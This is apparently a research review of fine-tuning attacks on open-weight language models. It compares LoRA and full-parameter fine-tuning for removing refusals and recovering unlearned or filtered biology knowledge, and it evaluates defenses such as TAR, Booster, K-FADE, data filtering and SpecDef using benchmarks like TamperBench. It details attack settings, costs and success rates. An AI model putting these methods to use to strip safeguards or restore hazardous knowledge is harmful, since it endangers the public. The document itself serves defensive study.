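Evaluators don't fully cover either of these sets. They run between a few and a few dozen attacks, each with one dataset, learning rate, training length and random seed, so each attack tests a single end point. Booster passes with 1,000 examples and mostly fails with 2,500. Both results are for LoRA, yet the first would have been a poor predictor of the second. Results are even less likely to carry over between LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning, because the training path changes too, so developers have to test both.

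The implication would hold only if every set of weights within some distance of the released ones were safe. Vaccine, Booster and Patcher are designed to achieve something like this by training a model to tolerate a simulated perturbation. But each method simulates only one direction at a time, out of billions.

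## Recovering unlearned or filtered knowledge with each type of update

Most defenses against LoRA attacks are designed to keep a model refusing harmful requests. A developer can also try to limit what the model knows, by making it unlearn hazardous knowledge or by filtering hazardous text out of the training data.

Restoring a model's willingness to answer harmful requests takes a change in only a few directions. If an unlearned model still holds the facts in its weights, fine-tuning only has to restore access to them, which may take an equally small change. A filtered model does not hold the facts, so the attacker has to supply them as training data and the update has to store them. A LoRA adapter has limited capacity to store new facts, so any advantage of full fine-tuning over LoRA is most likely to appear with filtered models.

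### Eight unlearning methods against eleven attacks

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 attacks on 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. These were eight checkpoints from each of eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge, plus the public TAR model. Five of the attacks change only the prompt. Of the six that tamper with the model, two add a trained perturbation to its activations, one deletes 15 percent of its weights, and three fine-tune it: full fine-tuning on biology papers, LoRA on biology papers, and LoRA on harmless encyclopedia articles.

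Besides RMU, RepNoise and TAR, the methods include gradient difference, which raises the loss on hazardous text while keeping it low on ordinary text, and ELM, which trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject. Representation rerouting (RR), also called circuit breaking, makes the activations on hazardous text orthogonal to the original ones. PB&J removes the parts of the activations that hazardous text depends on most. Latent adversarial training (LAT) strengthens RMU by perturbing the activations during training.

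The table gives WMDP biology accuracy in percent for each method's best checkpoint. The last column shows what share of the drop from the original 70 percent the best tampering attack reversed.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Drop reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 | |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 | 93% |
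| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 | 70% |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 | 84% |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 | 88% |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 | 102% |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 | 91% |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 | 19% |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 | 85% |

Prompts recovered at most 14 points. Tampering recovered more than 30 points from every method except TAR, and fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. TAR resisted these attacks, but it left the model barely able to write. Gradient difference damaged the model about as badly, yet tampering reversed nearly all of the unlearning, so damaging a model is not enough to protect it. TAR also benefited from short attacks. Che and colleagues report a limit of 16 steps and 128 examples, though their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. In tests by TAR's own developers, the LoRA attack that restored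 its biology score to 68 percent ran for 500 steps.

The smallest attack, a single full-parameter step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers, raised accuracy by more than 25 points against six of the eight methods. The excerpts total at most 33,000 tokens and were chosen to leave out the hazardous material, yet training on them restored correct answers to roughly 300 questions. The step can't have taught the model those answers, so most of them must still have been in the weights.

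It is harder to tell which type of update did better, because the table lists the best tampering results without naming the attacks that produced them. Che and colleagues write that LoRA and full fine-tuning performed differently from case to case, and they judge each model by the better of the two. By that measure, fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

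The tests also used unequal conditions for the two types of update. LoRA's learning rates were one to five times those of full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* found that the best ratio was about ten, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* puts it at 20 to 100, depending on model size. The adapters had the same rank and scale as in the TAR tests, so at equal learning rates their first step was about 14 times shorter than a full-parameter step. Full fine-tuning therefore has an advantage in attacks of one or two steps. This matters for a benchmark that counts steps, but hardly matters to an attacker, who can run 50 LoRA steps in minutes.

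Che and colleagues trained some of the safeguards as LoRA adapters, using rank 256 for gradient difference, 64 for ELM and 16 for RR. A rank-16 attack on the same matrices could cancel the RR safeguard exactly, as with LoX. But RMU and RepNoise, which change the original weights directly, also lost most of their effect, so the low rank of some safeguards is probably not the main weakness.

### Does success with LoRA predict success with full fine-tuning?

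Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation in the results of 11 attacks on 65 models. Three patterns accounted for 89 percent of it. The strongest separated LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology text from all the other attacks.

Prompt attacks predicted one another well, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97 across the models. Tampering attacks were less consistent. When the researchers grouped attacks by how similarly they performed, LoRA and full fine-tuning were less alike than prompt attacks and attacks on the activations were. Fine-tuning on harmless text behaved more like pruning and the simpler prompt attacks.

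Taken at face value, these results mean that a developer who has tested an unlearned model with LoRA still knows rather little about how it would withstand full fine-tuning. The update type may not explain the whole difference, because the attacks also differed in data, learning rate and length, and the full-parameter attacks varied a good deal from one another.

 The 65 models are not independent either, since they come from one base model and most are snapshots of the same eight training runs.

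Che and colleagues ran the same kind of test on refusal, using nine public variants of Llama 3 8B. Developers had trained eight of them to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with everything. Fine-tuning attacks of 2 to 16 steps, on 16 or 64 examples, broke the safety training of all eight models trained to refuse. On each of the eight, fine-tuning was more effective than the best prompt attack.

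The strongest pattern had the same sign for every attack, so a model that was vulnerable to one attack tended to be vulnerable to the others. That would fit the idea that refusal depends on something small that many kinds of change can disable. But the pattern may also be due to the ninth model, which complied from the start, so no attack could raise its score much.

### Tests that use only full fine-tuning

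McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tried to make unlearning more precise. Their method, K-FADE, changes the weights $\theta$ in a few large steps:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,G^{-1}\,\nabla L_F(\theta).$$

$L_F$ rises as hazardous text becomes less likely, and $G$ measures how much each change in the weights would alter the model's predictions on ordinary text. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ makes the step long in directions that barely affect those predictions and short in the others. The exact $G$ would have as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so K-FADE approximates it separately for each weight matrix as a product of two much smaller matrices.

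Eight such steps lowered Zephyr 7B's WMDP biology score from 64.3 to 30.1 percent, about the same score as with RMU and ELM. MMLU fell only from 58.4 to 57.2, and the steps changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions about 45 percent less than RMU did.

McKinney and colleagues attacked all three unlearned models with 200 steps of full fine-tuning (1,600 training sequences) on encyclopedia articles, harmless biology papers, or a small part of the hazardous collection. The models regained nearly all their biology accuracy. The encyclopedia articles alone returned the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE resisted these articles best, but training on biology papers, including the harmless ones, undid its unlearning. McKinney and colleagues conclude that K-FADE does not protect open weights.

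They did find a use for it when the model is offered through a fine-tuning service. Adding the difference between the unlearned and original weights to a fine-tuned model suppressed the knowledge again, even after training on hazardous text. This worked better with K-FADE than with the other methods. However, someone who has downloaded the model can skip this step.

McKinney and colleagues did not test a LoRA attack. It probably would have worked too, since encyclopedia articles can't have taught the models virology. The uneven results against TAR are a reason for some caution, though.

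*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), a benchmark for tamper defenses, limits its threat model to attackers who use full fine-tuning to recover removed knowledge. It runs four attacks of 500 steps and tests the model every 100 steps. At each point it multiplies safety, measured as the error rate on WMDP biology, by average accuracy on general tests. The final score reflects the area under the curve of these products.

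Testing throughout the attack is useful because a defense that fails after 50 steps can end with the same score as one that lasts 400. But a model can also score well because it had little knowledge of biology to begin with. Phi-3 Mini, an undefended model with under 4 billion parameters, had the highest score, 0.358. Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 with LAT and 0.297 with RR, while the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Each test had 100 questions, too few for such differences to mean much.

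TAR came last at 0.145. Its average error rate on hazardous biology questions was 92 percent, compared with 75 percent for random guessing among four answers. The model was therefore probably failing to give valid answers.

None of these scores covers LoRA, so a defense could rank first and still fail against LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources than full-parameter fine-tuning. This is roughly what happened to TAR's original claims.

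### Models that never read the hazardous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter flags documents that contain at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version discards every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining data. The weak version does the same in pretraining, but in a final training stage on higher-quality text it keeps flagged documents that a classifier labels harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

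O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether shortcuts could answer the WMDP biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. Three other models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question, so the team scored those questions separately. They also ran a version of the test in which the model never sees the four answers side by side. The table gives accuracy in percent.

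| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Other questions | Answers not shown together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |

A model that has read almost none of the relevant text still scores about 40 percent on the full test. The unlearned Llama models scored between 24 and 32 percent, lower than ignorance alone would explain, so unlearning had apparently also stopped them from using the clues in the answers. Part of their recovery, perhaps the rise to a score of 40 percent or somewhat higher, may therefore be regained test-taking skill. This makes RMU's 57 percent look less like a full recovery of knowledge, though ELM's 71 percent is hard to explain any other way.

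O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models with two full-parameter and two LoRA runs. Each run made two passes through WMDP's 24,453 biology papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The longest comparable attack they found in earlier work had 3,000 steps, and most had fewer than 1,000. The filtered models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, with or without LAT.

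The two kinds of safeguard differ most clearly when the training data is harmless. When the team trained on encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not rise, because those models had no suppressed knowledge for the training to uncover.

Whether full fine-tuning gained an advantage over these long runs remains open, because O'Brien and colleagues plot only the mean and standard deviation of all four attacks. The spread does limit the possible gap. If the two full-parameter runs average $F$ and the two LoRA runs average $L$, the variance of the four results is at least $(F-L)^2/4$, so

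$$|F - L| \le 2\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A narrow band around the mean would rule out a large difference, while a wide one could come from the update type or from other differences between runs. Averaging also hides the best attack, the same problem as in TAR's evaluation.

Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle in itself. The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only proxies for dangerous knowledge.

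An attacker who has the right documents may not need to train the model on them. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did about as well on questions as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the passage, but no combination of defenses worked when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage with each question. Such an attacker gains less from the model, since they could read the documents themselves.

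Filtering toxic and harmful text out of the training data made a chat model only slightly more resistant to being fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues attacked this model and one trained without the filtering, both with 1.7 billion parameters and taken from an earlier study, using full fine-tuning and LoRA for 1,218 steps. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for a general tendency such as compliance. The models were small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

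### How much an adapter can hold

Research on ordinary training helps predict when the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning should matter. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared the two on code and mathematics, with up to 20 billion tokens of further pretraining. LoRA tends to fall behind when the data resemble pretraining data in kind and quantity, as they did here. However, LoRA preserved more of the models' earlier abilities. After 20 billion tokens of code, the score on tests of those abilities was 0.617 with rank-256 LoRA and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. In mathematics the scores were almost equal, at 0.616 and 0.613, although the full-parameter run was shorter.

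Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less even at equal accuracy, so its lower forgetting is not simply a result of learning less. But the effect reversed at high learning rates, so an attacker who raises the learning rate to make LoRA learn faster may lose this advantage.

In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate for each. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved along nearly the same curve. Lower ranks eventually fell behind it, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. They kept learning, but less efficiently, as if the adapter were running out of capacity. Early in training, the curves for different ranks were almost identical, so rank should make little difference to a short attack.

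A rough calculation shows where the limit might lie. Suppose that each trainable parameter can store two bits, and that each token of new text contains $b$ bits the model has to learn. With $N$ tokens and $p$ parameters per unit of rank, the adapter is full at rank

$$r^* = \frac{bN}{2p}.$$

For Llama 3 8B with adapters on all seven modules, $p$ is about 2.6 million, and the *Deep Ignorance* models are similar in size. The value of $b$ is uncertain. A model can already predict much of any text, and much of the rest is wording that an attacker doesn't need, so the table uses both 1 and 0.1.

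| Training text | Distinct tokens | $r^*$ if $b = 1$ | $r^*$ if $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attack by Che and colleagues | up to 0.2 million | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Biology papers in *Deep Ignorance* | 152 million | 29 | 3 |
| Everything the strong filter removed from pretraining | about 42 billion | 8,000 | 800 |

The last row assumes that the discarded documents were of average length. No attacker would need all of that text, since the filter was deliberately broad and most of what it removed was probably harmless. Recovering all of it would take a rank of 8,000, which is more than the matrices have, so only full fine-tuning would work at that scale.

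LoRA may not be able to use all the capacity its parameter count implies. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* reports that trained LoRA updates often concentrate in far fewer directions than their nominal rank allows, and that raising the rank often doesn't bring them closer to what full fine-tuning learns. The paper suggests training difficulties as a possible cause. Thinking Machines' results are more favorable to LoRA, but two different updates can reach the same loss.

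### What this predicts for attackers

An adapter's capacity should not matter for recovering suppressed knowledge. The attacks by Che and colleagues used so little text that even a rank-one adapter had far more capacity than it needed. Any gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in their results must therefore come from the learning rate, the number of steps or the path that training takes. LoRA's success against TAR is also consistent with capacity not being the limit.

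For filtered knowledge, how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning should depend on how much relevant text the attacker has collected. With a few thousand pages, the two should do about equally well. With a corpus like the WMDP papers, LoRA might do worse at a very low rank, but rank 64 should be enough. Full fine-tuning should do clearly better only with billions of tokens of relevant text, and an attacker with that much text could probably also pay for the hardware.

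Nobody has published the comparison that would test this. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models, so another team could train them on the same papers with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at several ranks, tune each setup separately, and report each result. The team would also need to measure general ability after each run, because full fine-tuning might recover more biology knowledge and still produce the less useful model.

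## TamperBench: both types of update, each tuned, against 21 models

TamperBench, a 2026 benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, attacks 21 open-weight models. To test refusal, it runs full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same harmful data, and it searches for effective settings for each fine-tuning attack on each model.

### How the search works

Sixteen of the models are ordinary releases from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They form eight pairs, each with a base model and its chat version. The other five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that the developers of various defenses hardened and published.

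Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. The ninth, an embedding attack, leaves the weights unchanged and trains a prompt made of arbitrary numbers.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with answers that comply | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful examples in translation | Yes | No |
| Jailbreak-tuning, three variants | No | Yes |
| Harmless text from books | Yes | Yes |

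For each of the eight, a search program tries 40 combinations of settings and uses the early results to choose the later ones. After every run it measures the StrongREJECT score and the accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. Hossain and colleagues then report the most harmful run that cost the model at most 10 percent of its original accuracy:

$$\max_{t \le 40} S(\theta_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\theta_t) \ge 0.9\,U(\theta_0).$$

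Here $\theta_0$ stands for the released weights, $\theta_t$ for the weights after run $t$, $S$ for the StrongREJECT score and $U$ for MMLU-Pro accuracy.

The whole benchmark takes 21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 fine-tuning runs, but an attacker targeting one model needs only 40. In an earlier version of the paper, which used less training data, 40 runs took about three hours on one A100. Those three hours would cost less than five dollars at the rental price Gade and colleagues assumed in 2023, so an ordinary attacker could easily afford a search like this.

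### Why separate tuning is fairer

The prompt-safety experiments by Alderete and colleagues show how much the learning rate can distort a comparison of full fine-tuning and LoRA. Replacing the conventional rate with a separate one for each method raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.88 percentage points and lowered that of full fine-tuning by 0.56. LoRA, which had trailed, then led by just under 0.4 points. The standard deviation of LoRA's results across random seeds also fell, from 1.99 points to 0.65.

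TamperBench searches learning rates that span a factor of 1,000, a range wide enough for both methods even if their best rates are ten times apart. Both harmful attacks use 1,350 examples from the same collection, the same batch size and the same choice of training lengths. In the earlier version of the paper, full fine-tuning had to use smaller batches to fit in memory, so the two attacks were less closely matched.

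The search still puts LoRA at a disadvantage in one respect, because its 40 runs must also cover four ranks, a space four times as large. Another feature probably puts full fine-tuning at a disadvantage. The search program optimizes only for the StrongREJECT score, and Hossain and colleagues apply the limit on lost accuracy afterwards, so any run that wrecks the model is wasted. Full fine-tuning probably wastes more runs this way, because the upper end of the shared range of learning rates is much harsher for it. By the formula for the first training step, a LoRA attack with TamperBench's scale takes a first step about 7 to 20 times shorter than full fine-tuning at the same learning rate, depending on the rank (for a matrix with 4,096 inputs).

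### Average scores of 0.82 and 0.81

Across the 21 models, full fine-tuning on harmful data reached a mean StrongREJECT score of 0.82 and LoRA reached 0.81. The strongest attack, a form of jailbreak-tuning, averaged 0.84. It also uses LoRA, so its small lead comes from its training data rather than the type of update. Hossain and colleagues did not run this attack with full fine-tuning.

Every model's safeguards failed under at least one attack, and each model's worst score was above 0.74. Some models had weak safeguards to begin with. In the earlier version, Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.65 before any tampering.

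The LoRA attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3 left open whether full fine-tuning would have produced a more capable harmful model. The parts of the StrongREJECT score help to answer this, and the earlier version gives them separately for Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over the malicious attacks. The model still refused 15 percent of requests, and its answers averaged 4.58 out of 5 for specificity and 4.64 for convincingness. Rescaling the two ratings and putting them into the formula gives

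$$(1 - 0.15) \times \frac{0.895 + 0.910}{2} \approx 0.77,$$

which matches the reported average. Remaining refusals cost the attacker about 15 percent of the possible score and weak answers about 10 percent of what was left. If full fine-tuning produced clearly better answers than LoRA, the overall scores would probably differ by more than 0.01. At up to 8 billion parameters, then, the benchmark offers no sign that an attacker gains much by training all the weights.

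The stronger method varied by model. In the earlier version, LoRA scored at least as high as full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models while preserving general ability about as well or better. This is weak evidence for LoRA, because the 14 include ties and a fair coin lands heads at least 14 times in 21 tosses about 9 percent of the time. Those attacks also used only 64 harmful examples and the unequal batch sizes. With more data and equal batches, full fine-tuning scored higher by a hundredth of a point.

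Other factors affected the scores much more than the update type did. The earlier version used two automatic judges, which both gave Llama 3 8B Instruct an average of 0.77 over the malicious attacks but disagreed on Qwen3-8B, with averages of 0.74 and 0.57. The best LoRA runs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored about 0.63 with 64 harmful examples and about 0.70 with 3,000. The model's earlier training also had an effect, but its direction differed between two families. The chat version of Qwen3-8B averaged lower than its base model (0.74 compared with 0.83), while Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged higher than its base model (0.77 compared with 0.70).

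### Harmless data, tuned for harm

Fine-tuning on text from books tended to weaken refusals with either type of update, and in the earlier version it reduced general ability only slightly. The score, averaged over full fine-tuning and LoRA, was 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and between 0.41 and 0.62 for the versions of Llama 3 8B.

These figures overstate how harmful a typical developer's model would become. The training data was harmless, but the search looked for the settings that made the model most harmful, so each score is the worst of 40 results. Developers normally choose the LoRA rank and the layers to adapt according to how well the model learns its new task, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues note.

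The distinction matters because the settings had a large effect when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless data. Tuning both methods for harm compares the most damage each could do by accident. Finding out which is safer for a well-meaning developer would require tuning both for the developer's task and then measuring refusals.

### What happens without the utility limit

The limit on lost accuracy has its clearest effect on Qwen3-8B. When Hossain and colleagues picked the full fine-tuning run by StrongREJECT score alone, the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59 to 18 percent. Guessing scores about 10 percent because each question has ten options, so the attack removed roughly five-sixths of the model's accuracy above chance. The limit rules out any run that takes this model below about 53 percent.

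Without the limit, the benchmark would have counted a badly damaged model as the most dangerous one, because StrongREJECT does not measure whether answers are correct.

In the earlier version, other models also lost accuracy under full-parameter attacks. ReFAT, a Llama 3 model defended by simulating the erasure of its refusal direction during training, fell from 40 percent to zero. Qwen3-4B lost about 22 points after full-parameter fine-tuning on the translated harmful data.

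These collapses suggest that LoRA did less damage, as does the count of 14 models, which took general ability into account. LoRA also tends to cause less forgetting in ordinary training. But the collapses come from runs that Hossain and colleagues selected for harmfulness alone, out of a range of learning rates whose upper end suits LoRA better. Once they applied the limit, full fine-tuning still averaged 0.82, so it can remove refusals without wrecking the model, though probably at fewer of the settings in the range. For an attacker who runs 40 trials and discards the failures, having fewer usable settings wastes only a little GPU time.

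A more direct test would compare the accuracy of the two attacked models at equal harmfulness. The limit hides most of the difference in accuracy, since runs that lose 1 percent and 9 percent of their accuracy both pass. With 560 questions, the sampling error on one accuracy score is also about 2 points, a third of the drop allowed for Qwen3-8B. Comparing a model before and after an attack is probably somewhat more precise, because a model that keeps its abilities will get many of the same questions right both times.

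When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10 percent, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming also fell by at least 10 percent in 79 to 89 percent of cases. This supports using MMLU-Pro to reject broken models, but a model that passes may still have lost other abilities. Volkov's Llama 3 8B, for example, lost ability in mathematics while its MMLU score hardly changed.

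The exact limit matters more for some models than others. Raising it from 10 to 20 percent allowed noticeably more harmful versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. An attacker who needs only fluent text might accept a loss of up to 20 percent.

### The five published defenses

Each of the five defended versions of Llama 3 8B failed against at least one attack. The defenses were ReFAT, representation rerouting, LAT, TAR and CRL. CRL trains the model to represent all harmful prompts in much the same way so that it cannot answer them in detail.

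TAR, which trains a model against simulated full fine-tuning, held up best when each model was judged by the most harmful attack on it. The most harmful attack on TAR scored 0.12 lower than the most harmful attack on the ordinary model. TAR's advantage was 0.21 in the earlier version, which used less training data and shorter attacks. The stronger attacks probably account for much of the change.

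TAR also made the model much less accurate before any attack, with only 16 percent of MMLU-Pro questions answered correctly, compared with 44 percent for the ordinary model. Part of the loss came from formatting, since 22 percent of the TAR model's answers did not give the letter of an option. When a language model graded the answers by their content, the score rose to 24 percent, still far below the others. The limit on lost accuracy is relative to each model's starting score, so an attack on TAR only had to leave the model at 14.4 percent, not far above guessing. An attack that counts as successful against TAR therefore yields a much less useful model than a successful attack on any of the other four.

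CRL showed almost the opposite pattern in the earlier version. It lowered the average score over the malicious attacks by 0.25 but the worst score by only 0.01. Most of the improvement in the average came from refusals, since the CRL model still refused 38 percent of requests after an attack, compared with 15 percent for the ordinary model. CRL was designed to resist prompts and embedding attacks, so it is unsurprising that at least one fine-tuning attack got through.

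The average cannot show whether CRL resists one update type better than the other, because it pools LoRA and full-parameter attacks.

### Seven defenses rebuilt

Published defended models are mostly versions of Llama 3 8B, so it is hard to tell whether a defense works in general or only on that model. Hossain and colleagues therefore reimplemented seven alignment-stage defenses, checked that each behaved roughly as its developers had described, and applied them to three models.

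| Defense | What it does | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Makes harmful training slow | Score after a LoRA attack on Llama 2 7B: 0.03, against 0.18 without the defense |
| T-Vaccine | Trains safe answers while shifting selected layers | 7% harmful answers after an attack; its developers reported 15% |
| TAR | Trains against simulated attacks | Average score over five attacks: 0.717, against 0.760 |
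| CRL | Makes harmful prompts hard to tell apart inside the model | Success rate of an automated prompt attack: 5%, against 15% |
| CTRL | Rewrites training text so that it is more predictable | Score after a LoRA attack on Llama 3.1 8B: 0.37, against 0.58 |
| SDD | Makes harmful training ruin the model's other abilities | Resisted 10 harmful examples; 50 or 100 lowered MMLU-Pro |
| RSN-Tune | Retrains only the neurons tied to safety | No benefit found, even with the developers' own code |

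The checks show that attacks in this field are often mild. The attack used in the Booster check left even an undefended Llama 2 7B with a score of only 0.18, whereas LoRA averaged 0.81 in the main tests. The rebuilt version of TAR gave only a small benefit against the same five refusal attacks that TAR's developers had used, all of them full-parameter.

For their last experiment, Hossain and colleagues weakened the LoRA attack by training for 64 steps on data that was 2 percent harmful, which amounts to about 20 harmful examples at the benchmark's usual batch size. They also searched for better settings for Booster and for a simplified form of TAR, with 30 trials each. The simplified TAR simulates a single step of plain gradient descent, whereas the original simulates 64 steps with a version of Adam.

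Tuning cut Booster's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against the weakened attack. This strengthens the suspicion that poor settings contributed to Booster's weak result against full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5.

Against the full-strength LoRA attack, however, every score stayed at 0.82 or above. LoRA attacks in the main search could run for up to 16 times as many steps as the weakened attack, using only harmful data, so they could train the model on up to 800 times as many harmful examples, counting repeats. Booster slows harmful training, but an attacker who has the weights can keep training.

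The 0.07 is probably optimistic even for weak attacks. The search rated each version of a defense against one fixed attack, the weakened setting that had worked best on the undefended model. This let the defender adapt to the attack, which is the reverse of what happens after a real release. The search also scored only harmfulness, so it did not penalize settings that reduced the model's general ability.

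A tuned Booster could still be useful to a fine-tuning service, which may face attacks about as mild as the weakened one. The result is discouraging for open-weight models. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* (2026) that defenses do not yet seem strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe when someone wants to change it.

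The full-strength attack that defeated these defenses used LoRA, so they fail against the method that needs less compute, however well they resist full fine-tuning. The experiment does not show whether a well-tuned Booster would resist a mild full-parameter attack as well as it resisted a mild LoRA attack. The experiment's search trained Booster as a LoRA adapter, which may leave the model more vulnerable to full fine-tuning.

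### Larger models and larger datasets

The University of Waterloo describes the 21 models as leading open-weight models, but the largest has only 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues extended the tests to models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, using LoRA but not full fine-tuning. The direct comparison therefore covers only models small enough that almost anyone can afford either method. At 70 billion parameters, tuning a full-parameter attack in the same way would take 40 multi-GPU runs.

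The experiments also cover only refusal. TamperBench can test models that lack hazardous knowledge, but Hossain and colleagues left those for later work. Each attack uses 1,350 examples, which should fit easily within an adapter's capacity. Even if every example had the maximum length of 2,048 tokens, the training text would come to 2.8 million tokens. By the rough estimate used above for filtered knowledge, with one bit to learn per token, a rank-one adapter on Llama 3 8B could hold about twice that much. LoRA and full fine-tuning should therefore be about equally effective here, which is consistent with the benchmark's averages.

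## Defenses that make harmful training slow or unstable

Booster and TAR were both built by simulating particular attacks, and both failed against attacks that went further than the simulated ones or took a different path. Two newer defenses, SpecDef and SEAM, target gradient-based training in general. SpecDef rescales some of the weights so that training becomes unstable. SEAM alters the model so that gradient steps toward harmful behavior also damage the rest of the model. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both follow gradients, so one might expect these defenses to work against both.

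### Why a sharper loss forces smaller steps

Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is small enough for the curvature of the loss. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $L$, one step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $|1-\eta L|$. If $\eta$ exceeds $2/L$, this factor exceeds one, and every step lands farther from the minimum than the last. In a model with many weights, the most sharply curved direction sets the limit. Its curvature is the largest singular value of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This value is the most that $H$ can stretch a vector of unit length.

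*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* turns this limit into a defense. Its lead author, Domenic Rosati, also led the work on RepNoise. The paper starts from a standard result for gradient descent. To reach a point where the gradient is no longer than $\epsilon$, it is enough to take

$$k = \frac{\big(L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert\big)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ a point where the gradient is zero. Fine-tuned models usually end up close to where they started, so a developer can do little about the distance and has to raise $L$. Strictly, the formula gives a number of steps that suffices, so a larger $L$ does not prove that training must be slow. The stability limit is a more direct obstacle. If the attacker has to lower the learning rate until the updates vanish in rounding, training stops.

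The paper's main theorem connects the curvature to the weights. Some blocks of $H$ are products $PWQ$, where $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices and $P$ and $Q$ depend on the data and the other layers. Then

$$\sigma_1(H) \;\ge\; \sigma_i(P)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma_j(Q)\,\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2$$

for any $i$ and $j$, where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value. The cosines measure how well the main directions of neighboring matrices line up. If they line up badly, a cosine can be zero and the bound says nothing. Otherwise, a developer can raise the curvature as far as desired by enlarging $\sigma_1(W)$.

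SpecDef (spectral deformation) enlarges the largest singular values of a weight matrix $W$. Doing only this would break the model, so SpecDef replaces $W$ with two matrices, $D$ and $K$. $D$ is $W$ with its largest singular values multiplied by $\alpha$, and $K$ divides by $\alpha$ in the same directions, so $KD = W$ and the model computes what it did before. The usual version changes the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. It requires no training, and altering ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. Even at $\alpha = 10^9$, general benchmark scores changed by at most one point.

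### SpecDef against full fine-tuning

Rosati and colleagues ran two full-parameter attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, one to recover unlearned biology knowledge and one to remove refusals. Each run stopped when WMDP accuracy or the share of harmful answers passed 60 percent, or when the model collapsed. The researchers counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. The table gives the final score in percent, averaged over three runs, and whether none, some or all of the runs collapsed. The highest learning rate is 30 times the lowest.

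| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Biology, lowest rate | Biology, highest rate | Harmful answers, lowest rate | Harmful answers, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undefended) | 62, none | 65, none | 62, none | 75, none |
| 1,000 | 42, some | 22, all | 67, some | 25, some |
| 10,000 | 20, all | 19, all | 62, some | 16, all |
| 1,000,000 | 22, all | 18, all | 4, all | 3, all |

At a multiplier of one million, every run collapsed within ten steps. Smaller multipliers may help the attacker. At 10,000 and the lowest learning rate, the refusal attack stopped after an average of 13 steps, compared with 293 on the undefended model. At least one of those three runs had collapsed, and the classifier sometimes marks broken text as harmful, but the others may have produced working harmful models. Rosati and colleagues explain that a moderate multiplier enlarges the gradients, which speeds up training as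 long as it remains stable.

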